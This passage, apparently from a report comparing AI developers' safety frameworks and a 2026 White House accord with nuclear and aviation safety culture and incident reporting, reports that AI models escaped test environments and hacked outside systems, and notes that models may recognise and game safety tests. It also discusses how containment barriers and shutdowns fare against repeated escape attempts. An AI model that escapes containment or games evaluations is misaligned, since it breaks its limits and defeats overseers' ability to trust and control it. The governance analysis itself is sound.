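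Redundancy also protects less well against an AI agent than against an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that three independent barriers each stop 95 per cent of attempts. All three will fail together once in 8,000 attempts. That protects very well against a mechanic's slip that happens a few times a year. But agents can work without rest and in large numbers. If they make 8,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. A fourth barrier of the same quality would reduce it to about 5 per cent. With three barriers and an automatic shutdown after ten attempts, it would be about 1 in 800.

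The real figures are unknown, and an agent that learns from its failures would succeed more often than this calculation suggests. A single skill might also defeat every barrier, in which case the barriers are not independent. Robinson raised this problem with NPR when he asked what would happen if a model became better at escaping than people were at containing it. Still, the calculation suggests that a reliable shutdown can be more valuable than another layer of defence, which makes OpenAI's second incident more worrying than it may sound.

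AI developers also have no agreed measure of safe operation. A nuclear regulator can count unplanned shutdowns and track leaks, and although those figures misled the NRC at Davis-Besse, inspectors could still look for the missing evidence in the filters and coolers. AI developers test their models before release, but a model, unlike corroded metal, may recognise a test and pass it without being safe. "Run it like a nuclear plant" therefore doesn't specify what operators should watch or at what reading they should stop.

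AI products also change much faster. Twelve frontier launches in three and a half years averaged one every three and a half months, whereas a reactor may run for decades on much the same design. Soviet engineers discovered the control rods' effect three years before the accident, and the fault was still there when it happened. An AI developer may replace a model before anyone understands what was wrong with it, and evidence that the old model operated safely may not apply to the new one. Software has the advantage that a developer can correct it everywhere at once. But if each model needs "time-consuming planning" of the nuclear kind, there will be fewer models, so much of Robinson's proposal is a demand to slow down.

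Competition makes that demand hard for one company to meet alone. AI developers win customers by releasing a better model first, whereas electricity companies rarely win them by being the first to start up a more powerful reactor. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed, as Tom's Hardware reports, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". Huang said the laboratories should shut if the experiments had become unsafe, and he pointed to the civil and criminal liability companies could face. A developer with an excellent safety culture might lose its lead to a less careful one, so a diagnosis that considers only the company's own attitudes leaves out the competition that helps shape them.

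INSAG's 1988 principles placed safety culture alongside the operator's ultimate responsibility and an independent regulator, so the nuclear industry did not rely on culture alone. After a White House meeting on 29 September 2026, the leading American AI companies committed to internal controls and outside assessment, which The Straits Times describes as self-regulation in place of government rules. Robinson wanted to look deeper than new laws, but he also told NPR that government could make redundancy an expectation. These positions are compatible, and the second is closer to how nuclear power works, since an inspector can keep a plant closed without waiting for its managers to become humbler.

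## What AI developers' safety documents commit to

Nuclear operators work under licences that a regulator can suspend, whereas frontier AI developers' obligations come largely from documents they wrote themselves or chose to sign. These are their frontier safety frameworks, the European Union's code of practice and, since 29 September 2026, an accord with the White House. California law also requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European code has a measure on safety culture, but most of the other provisions concern reports, approvals and technical controls.

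### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, is 21 pages long and does not contain the word "culture".

Anthropic's policy changed considerably in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the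 developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The firm commitments that remain are mostly procedural. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders that helps choose the directors.

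The RSO approves decisions about models, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the policy gets enough resources, handles reports of breaches and decides what unclear passages mean. Because the same person interprets the policy and handles reports of breaches, the RSO could dismiss a breach by interpreting the policy to allow it. Anthropic partly guards against this by letting staff report to an executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member.

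Under the RSP, ordinary employees may report a suspected breach, which Anthropic must then investigate, but they have no duty to report it and no other duties under the policy. Anthropic also promises to show at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Reports, so that they can object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July 2026, it had promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the promise because the company was growing and some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely. The rest of the staff now receive a version with minimal redactions.

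Breaches are easiest to detect where the policy sets a date or a number. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy, and the list is still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). In one case, it finished a round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. Both may have been sensible, but a looser rule produces fewer breaches even if the testing does not improve.

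Dated goals can also provide evidence of success. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of getting better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. By January 2027 it wanted an internal method that tested its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes that ran from April to September. Outsiders still have to trust this claim because Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, but it is specific enough for an auditor to check.

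### Other developers' frameworks

The other large developers' frameworks also concentrate on who decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results. As at Anthropic, any employee may raise a concern about a violation, but the framework does not require anyone to do so.

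Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies to models that reach a "critical capability level", at which they could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the framework's 2025 versions, the company may make such a model generally available only after a governance body has accepted the safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 gives the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. xAI's August 2025 framework provided for "risk owners", each responsible for a particular area of risk.

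These clauses settle some of the questions about authority that caused trouble on flight 2574, where mechanics gave their reports to the wrong supervisor. But a safety case that reaches a committee depends on hundreds of earlier choices by engineers, such as whether to rerun a test that gave an odd result, and the frameworks govern those choices much less closely than the committee's decision.

### What California requires

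California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came into force on 1 January 2026. Under it, a company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

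The framework must explain how the company:

- builds national, international and industry standards into its practices;
- sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- chooses safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside parties to assess the risks and safeguards;
- protects unreleased models from theft;
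- identifies and responds to serious safety incidents;
- manages risks from its own internal use of models, including models that evade oversight;
- decides when to update the framework;
- uses internal governance to make sure that all this happens.

The last item on the list comes closest to addressing culture, and a company could satisfy it with an organisation chart and a set of approval rules. The law largely lets the company decide what goes in its framework, but the company must then follow what it has published. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

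That gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. Anthropic notes in the RSP that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company's "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than the RSP and contains no binding provisions on the internal use of models. If he is right, Anthropic might still comply with SB 53, since a company can describe how it manages a risk without promising any specific action. Separate documents also have an advantage, because a company that faced a fine for missing any published goal would probably set easier ones. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments".

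### Europe's "healthy risk culture"

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025. Companies can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the code or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce those duties from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model. The Act also allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

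The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to creating, implementing and updating a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", the code's version of a frontier safety framework (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). They must also divide responsibility for large-scale risks among their staff and give those people enough time, money, information and computing power.

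Measure 8.3 then commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture". They must take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for these risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk", which is the code's term for the large-scale risks of advanced models. The measure gives seven examples of what would indicate such a culture:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's framework to staff.
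2. People can communicate clearly about decisions on risk and challenge them.
3. Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff understand the framework, know how to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on what they report.
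6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

These indicators make the phrase more than a catch-all. If a company's survey found that half its safety researchers were afraid to raise concerns, the company would have evidence, before any accident, against its claim to a healthy culture. But the indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory could point to a speech by its chief executive and a page on its website and never run a survey.

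Some indicators are also easier for a company to fail than others. A company fails one if it did not tell its workers about the whistleblower policy this year. Deciding whether reports lead to appropriate action requires judgement. An assessor would have to read the reports and find out what happened next, and the measure has no scoring method for this. INSAG's questions had none either, but they covered the work in much more detail.

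"Risk culture" comes from finance, and so do several of the indicators. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators, told bank supervisors to look at the tone from the top, accountability, communication and challenge, and incentives. The first three EU indicators cover much of the same material. This origin may also explain why the code uses the word "balanced". Banks earn money by taking risks, so their regulators try to prevent only excessive ones. INSAG asked for more in its definition of safety culture, which makes safety "an overriding priority". Under the code, two engineers could disagree about whether releasing a model was balanced, and both could be right.

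The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the culture measure. Meta refused to sign, so it was the only one of the five developers discussed above that had made no promise about risk culture under the code.

Outsiders can see little of how the signatories carry out the measure. Signatories must give their full frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but they need to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

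METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has written a template for companies that want to follow the code. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (METR, 2025) has a separate heading for "Promotion of a healthy risk culture" in its part on responsibility, alongside headings on defining responsibilities and allocating resources. A later version, which METR (2025) annotated to show where in the code each part comes from, keeps the heading. A company that followed the template would therefore have to write something specific about culture, which Anthropic does not do in the RSP.

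The RSP still meets some of the indicators without using the term. Anthropic commits to protecting people who report breaches from retaliation, telling the board every quarter what staff have reported, and collecting internal criticism of each Risk Report before the chief executive and the RSO approve it. It also published an updated policy on reporting breaches in March 2026. The RSP does not provide for a staff survey or link anyone's pay or promotion to how they handle risk. Anthropic may cover both elsewhere, since it says it uses other documents where regulations go beyond the RSP.

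### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 is about a page long. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), they agreed to establish four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
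2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking was a response to recent events. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models reached beyond their test environments.

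More companies attended the White House meeting than signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD among those who did not sign.

The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other, while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a "statement of principles". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories accepted in the text that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

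At first the accord had no deadlines either. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committee is less firm. Companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

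The auditors have to be in place a month before the companies need to have standards. Without a standard, an auditor can describe what a company does but has little basis for judging whether it is enough. Stan points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord leaves each company to find its own auditor and does not specify a testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards.

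In *Schellman CEO*, published in *Fortune*, Desai (2026), the head of an audit firm, asked who audits the auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because Schellman sells accredited assessments of AI systems, but the concern is reasonable, since a company that chooses and pays its auditor can avoid a strict one. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are more demanding than the accord. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice, and the company says it should not use reviewers who depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income.

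### Controls and culture

The accord's four clauses cover only controls, teams and audits. In its statement about "super intelligence", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the White House mentioned culture only in reference to America's "unmatched culture of innovation".

Controls are easier to check. If OpenAI's automatic shutdown is a control, an auditor can test it by running a harmless program that breaks the rules and seeing whether the system stops it. The company cannot pass that test by saying that its staff care about safety. The best-supported part of David Robinson's case against OpenAI is that one mistake could get past the safeguards. The accord addresses this because the second and third layers would each give someone a chance to discover that a shutdown did not work.

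But an auditor who tests the listed controls may never learn what the list is missing. At Davis-Besse, the control that limited leaks worked as intended while staff treated the real signs of trouble as routine. The EU code's measure on culture at least gives an assessor a reason to ask what staff no longer worry about.

On the day of the accord, for example, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. An audit of whether monitoring software was running would not have revealed that. Someone would have had to ask who gave the warnings, who received them and what happened next. The code's second and fifth indicators suggest questions of this kind. But OpenAI had signed the European code the year before, so its promise to promote a healthy risk culture evidently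 did not ensure that executives acted on warnings.

Outsiders who spend a long time inside a company could examine both its controls and its culture. Anthropic has begun working with what it calls embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. Amodei (2026) wrote in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". That is generous, because the accord requires only assessments by an independent auditor or evaluator, who could work from documents. An embedded evaluator could hear a manager postpone a test in a meeting, the kind of small observation that Britain's nuclear inspectors record under their warning flags. Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of development, but his five principles do not include culture.

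### The clauses compared

The table sets out the main governance clauses, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind in their 2025 versions.

| Who must act | What triggers the duty | What power they have | What record would show that it was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chief executive and RSO | A new Risk Report, every three to six months | Decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release | The published report, which must disclose each redaction |
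| Anthropic: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | A decision to proceed that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Approve the report or withhold approval | Their explicit approval, with no promise to publish it |
| Anthropic: outside reviewers of Risk Reports | A significantly redacted report on highly capable models | Read almost everything and publish their disagreements | A public review; Anthropic asks for it within 30 days |
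| Anthropic: outside reviewer of compliance | About one year since the last review | Assess whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good | The review, with no promise to publish it |
| Anthropic: staff (optional) | A suspected breach of the RSP | Report it, anonymously if they wish | The company's findings and its quarterly update to the board |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Evidence that a model may have reached a risk threshold | Recommend a course of action to the chief executive | The group's documented reasoning |
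| Google DeepMind: a governance body | Plans for general release of a model at a critical capability level | Accept or reject the safety case | The safety case and the decision on it |
| EU code: signatories | None, because the duty is continuous | Set incentives, reporting channels and the tone from the top | Survey results, reports from staff and what the company did about them |
| Accord: internal team | None after its formation, due by 31 December 2026 | Check the controls and see that the company fixes problems | Reports to the board committee |
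| Accord: outside auditor | Appointment by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing | Assess whether the controls work | Reports to the board committee |
| Accord: board committee | Reports from the teams and auditors | Ensure that the company fixes problems | Minutes of a first meeting, which companies aim to hold by 31 January 2027 |

Most of these records stay inside the company. The main exceptions are Anthropic's Risk Reports and the outside reviews of them. Anthropic must commission a review only if its models have crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. The company's leaders, its board or the Trust judge whether the redacted information is that important. The Trust can also request a review at any time, but that review may be private.

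Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has separate sections on how the company monitors its own use of its models, the limits of that monitoring, and the process for reviewing a model before staff use it. Readers can look for gaps in the argument, but they cannot tell from the report alone whether people follow the review process when they are in a hurry.

### How twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to measure how good the frameworks are. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the 2024 international AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Culture comes under governance,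 where SaferAI looks for evidence of a strong tone from the top, a strong risk culture and a culture in which people speak up.

The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, with a median of 18. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 per cent. A typical company could therefore gain 34 points by copying its competitors' best practices, but the remaining 48 points would require practices not found in any of the twelve documents. The most common gaps included not putting a number on how much risk the company would accept and not specifying the level of capability at which it would pause development.

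A company might score low because it reasonably left out a number that it could only have invented. An airline can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data on an AI model that deceives its developer. Missing data does not excuse the 34 points, however, because at least one competitor had already written something better on each of the criteria involved.

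SaferAI scored only documents, so a company could raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing anything its engineers do, and a careful company with a short framework would score badly. This matters most for the criteria on culture, because a framework can at most assert that leaders set the right tone. Anthropic has also replaced its framework since SaferAI scored it. The scored version still contained the commitment to pause, and version 3 contains Risk Reports and other new requirements, so the old score is a poor guide to the current policy.

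### Comparison with INSAG's demands

AI developers' documents come closer to meeting INSAG's policy requirements than the requirements at its other two levels. The accord covers lines of authority, internal scrutiny, outside review and attention from the board, but not resources. The RSP covers all five in some form, though it assigns internal scrutiny mainly to one officer.

The largest difference is over priorities. INSAG wanted top management to tell all staff that safety comes before production when the two conflict. Anthropic admits in the RSP that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it publishes goals partly to make sure the work gets done, but it does not say whether safety should come first. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic weighs the dangers of its models against their benefits to the world, and it may count among those benefits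 its own ability to do safety research and influence policy.

Anthropic's reason is that its competitors would continue without it. An AI developer can claim, perhaps correctly, that stopping would make the world more dangerous because a worse company would go ahead instead, whereas a nuclear operator could hardly say this about shutting down an unsafe reactor. But a developer could make this argument for almost any release, and the people who judge it work for a company that profits from releases. Requiring approval from the board and the Trust is a sensible response, though the directors also have a duty to the company's investors.

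The documents contain much less about managers. The EU code's provisions on responsibilities and incentives cover part of what INSAG asked of managers. Neither the RSP nor the accord covers staff training, bonuses, or the team leaders who decide day to day whether there is time for another test. Companies may have internal rules on these matters, but have not made them public commitments.

The documents give the least guidance on the questioning attitude that INSAG wanted from individuals at work. The EU code is about making it safe and easy to raise concerns. Anthropic's policy specifies whom an engineer should contact about a suspected breach, but it has no advice for an engineer who is about to change a setting on a test environment and is not sure what the setting does.

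## Reporting problems without being punished

An engineer who switches off the wrong safeguard and notices an hour later may be the only person who knows about it. If the engineer keeps quiet, the company misses a chance to learn from the mistake before a similar one does more harm. James Reason put this problem at the centre of his account of safety culture. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his 1997 book on organisational accidents, he complained that INSAG's definition described an ideal without explaining how to reach it. He thought managers could build a safety culture from practical parts, and rejected the idea that companies acquire one through something like a religious conversion.

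### Reason's five parts

- In an *informed culture*, the people who run a system know what currently makes it safe or unsafe. Reason regarded this as more or less the same thing as a safety culture.
- In a *reporting culture*, staff are willing to report their errors and near misses, which are events that could have done harm but did not.
- In a *just culture*, people can report honest mistakes without punishment. The organisation still punishes recklessness and sabotage, and everyone knows where the line is.
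- In a *flexible culture*, authority passes to whoever knows most when the pressure rises. Researchers saw this on a US Navy aircraft carrier, where officers deferred to lower-ranking specialists while most of the aircraft were flying and took charge again afterwards.
- In a *learning culture*, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its information and is willing to make large changes because of them.

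The last four together produce the first. Accidents in high-hazard industries are too rare to keep managers alert, so managers need a steady supply of smaller warnings. Most of these have to come from the staff who work closest to the hazards.

Those staff have several reasons to say nothing. A report means extra work, management may ignore it, and most people would rather forget their mistakes. Above all, they fear getting themselves or a colleague into trouble. Reason cites two specialists in aviation reporting, Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who warned that disciplining a single person over a report could stop the flow of useful reports. But Reason thought a complete amnesty would fail too, because staff usually know who the reckless people are and would not respect a system that let them carry on.

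Reason preferred to start with practices because they are easier to change than beliefs. In his 1998 article, he argued that people who begin to act differently may come to think differently. They may also follow the practices without believing in them, which is the main risk of building a culture from a list of parts.

### Honest errors and culpable acts

A just culture needs a way of telling honest mistakes from culpable acts. Reason's chapter provides a series of questions to ask about each unsafe act that contributed to an accident or a serious near miss:

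1. Did the person intend both the act and the harm? If so, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs? This is highly culpable, but less so if there was a medical reason.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, clear, correct and workable, the act may have been reckless. If not, the fault lies mainly with the system.
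4. Would someone else with similar qualifications and experience have done the same in that situation? This is the "substitution test", which Reason took from Neil Johnston. If the answer is yes, the person is probably blameless.
5. If the answer is no, did the organisation train or select the person badly? If it did, the error is still largely blameless. Otherwise it may have been negligent.

The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail crash fails the substitution test, because a properly trained technician would have done the job differently. But he was largely self-taught, and nobody had supervised him well enough to correct his bad habits. The inquiry found him hardworking and highly motivated. Under the fifth question, most of the blame therefore shifts from him to the railway.

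The third question would matter most for the evening supervisor in the flight 2574 case, who kept the work cards that should have shown which screws were missing. If other supervisors also kept the cards when a shift started a job early, the hangar was in effect following its own procedure instead of the written one. If only he did this, he looks more culpable. Evidence from other nights would have helped to decide how to treat him, and would also have tested John Lauber's claim about the airline's culture.

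Reason estimated that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless, though he based this on experience and gave no data. Whether an act is judged blameless also depends on who judges it, since a manager who wrote an unworkable procedure has an interest in finding that it was workable. Reason suggested leaving some of these judgments to a "jury" of the person's peers.

### How aviation collects reports

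In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

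The FAA started a reporting programme the following May, but it is also the body that punishes pilots. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from an American pilots' association, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the programme. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and still works in much the same way. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the steps:

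1. Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, online or by post. Most reports come from pilots, but controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators also use the system.
2. Two analysts read each report within five working days. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
3. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can correct it.
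4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify something. This would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start.
5. NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of filing. It then deletes the identifying details and destroys the original report.
6. Reports that analysts select for fuller study go into a public database, and some appear in a monthly newsletter.

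The proof of filing matters because the FAA protects people who report from penalties. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold. The violation must not have been deliberate, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years, and the pilot must have filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

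This offer helps careful people who slip once much more than people who slip repeatedly. It covers only the FAA's penalties, so an employer that learns of the mistake some other way can still discipline the pilot. Because accidents are excluded, the protection is strongest for near misses, which the FAA would otherwise be least likely to hear about.

An alert can be about something as ordinary as painted markings. In 2023 NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), passed on a concern about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standard but were hard to see in bad weather, and that it would repaint and enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the edge of the runway. NASA could not have ordered these changes, because ASRS has no authority to correct the problems it passes on.

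ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. In April 2026 NASA reported that it generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though in February it received 8,846. Since 1976 ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports and issued 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Pilots filed 69 per cent of the February reports and mechanics only 3 per cent, so the system probably receives far fewer reports about problems like the missing screws on flight 2574 than about events in the cockpit.

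The case for ASRS rests more on particular hazards it has found than on statistics. Nobody can count the accidents it has prevented, and a rising number of reports does not mean that flying is getting more dangerous. Some evidence comes from British Airways, where Reason writes that reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while the number in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. But the airline assigned those categories itself, and other things changed in those years. In a Swedish study of ordinary workplace accidents, a reporting scheme produced more suggestions from staff but no significant fall in accidents. After training in how to recognise incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe but no less frequent.

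### Europe's legal version

The European Union has turned much of this into law. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report more significant events within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. The employer must also analyse the event and, if it finds a real or possible risk, send the authority its final results, normally within three months. Authorities put the reports into a shared European database. Staff can also report less serious events voluntarily.

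Employers may not punish staff for what they report. Outside criminal law, governments may not take action over unintentional breaches that they learned of only through a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Companies must also write their own just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives.

Unlike the FAA's waiver, the European law protects reporters from their employers. But it sends most compulsory reports through the employer, so it depends more on whether staff trust the company.

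### Boeing

Boeing's case shows that using the right vocabulary about safety can achieve little. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress ordered an independent review of the company's safety culture. The FAA appointed 24 experts, who began work in March 2023. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, considered seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews and met employees at six sites.

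Boeing's documents described a positive safety culture in terms of Reason's five parts. In its February 2024 report, the panel called the company's implementation of these parts "inadequate and confusing" and found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation. Boeing's procedures followed international standards, but they were complicated and kept changing, and many employees did not understand their role in them.

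Interviewees also doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The panel looked closely at the Boeing engineers who check designs on the FAA's behalf and may have to find against their own employer. Boeing had reorganised these engineers' management, which reduced opportunities for interference, but the panel concluded that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn.

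The interviews could not show how many people Boeing had punished. This matters less for a reporting system than it would in court, because staff decide whether to report based on what they think will happen. The findings are good evidence about Boeing's reporting culture and just culture, but weaker evidence about how much danger had gone unreported.

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. The panel did not investigate particular accidents, but the NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the work, so nobody knew to check it. The cause closely resembled that of the flight 2574 accident more than 30 years earlier.

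Boeing gave the FAA a plan to improve safety and quality in May 2024. The company promoted Speak Up, its internal reporting channel, and said that reports in the first two months of 2024 were more than 500 per cent higher than a year before. This could mean that staff trusted the channel more, that they had more to report, or that the blowout had reminded them of it. It would be more useful to know how many reports led to a repair or a changed procedure, and how quickly. In the autumn of 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying some of its own aircraft and raised the limit on 737 production from 38 to 42 a month. The regulator evidently had more confidence in Boeing's factories, but that is only indirect evidence that employees were less afraid to report problems.

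### What AI developers offer

Anthropic's policy on reporting and retaliation covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Staff can report by name, or anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting tool, and they can bypass the Responsible Scaling Officer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, pointed out that other misconduct came under separate policies that Anthropic had not published.

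In the RSP, Anthropic commits to investigate reports, update the board every quarter, and tell the board promptly if it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. It says only that it "may" tell the public about such a breach. It also commits not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause must be free to say that the clause exists.

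Two other provisions come closer to near-miss reporting. In March 2026 Anthropic announced a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible breaches, which might suit an engineer who is unsure whether anything has gone wrong. The company must also describe in its Risk Reports any noteworthy cases in which its safeguards temporarily differed from its earlier account of them. If someone switched off a safeguard by mistake, the lapse could therefore become public, provided somebody noticed it and thought it noteworthy.

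OpenAI was the first large developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. The campaign appeal *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* notes that it did so only under public pressure. In 2024, former employees had objected to agreements that could cost them their shares if they criticised the company. The current version of the policy dates from January 2026 and covers investigations, confidentiality and retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

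The institute found no full public policy at the other seven companies it examined. Google has a code of conduct with reporting channels and a promise of no retaliation. Meta's whistleblower policy is available only to the people it covers, and the company said it was developing a separate process for AI risks. Mistral says it has a policy, but outsiders cannot read it. An unpublished policy may protect staff well, but an employee cannot show it to a lawyer or a union without taking it out of the company.

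### California's protections

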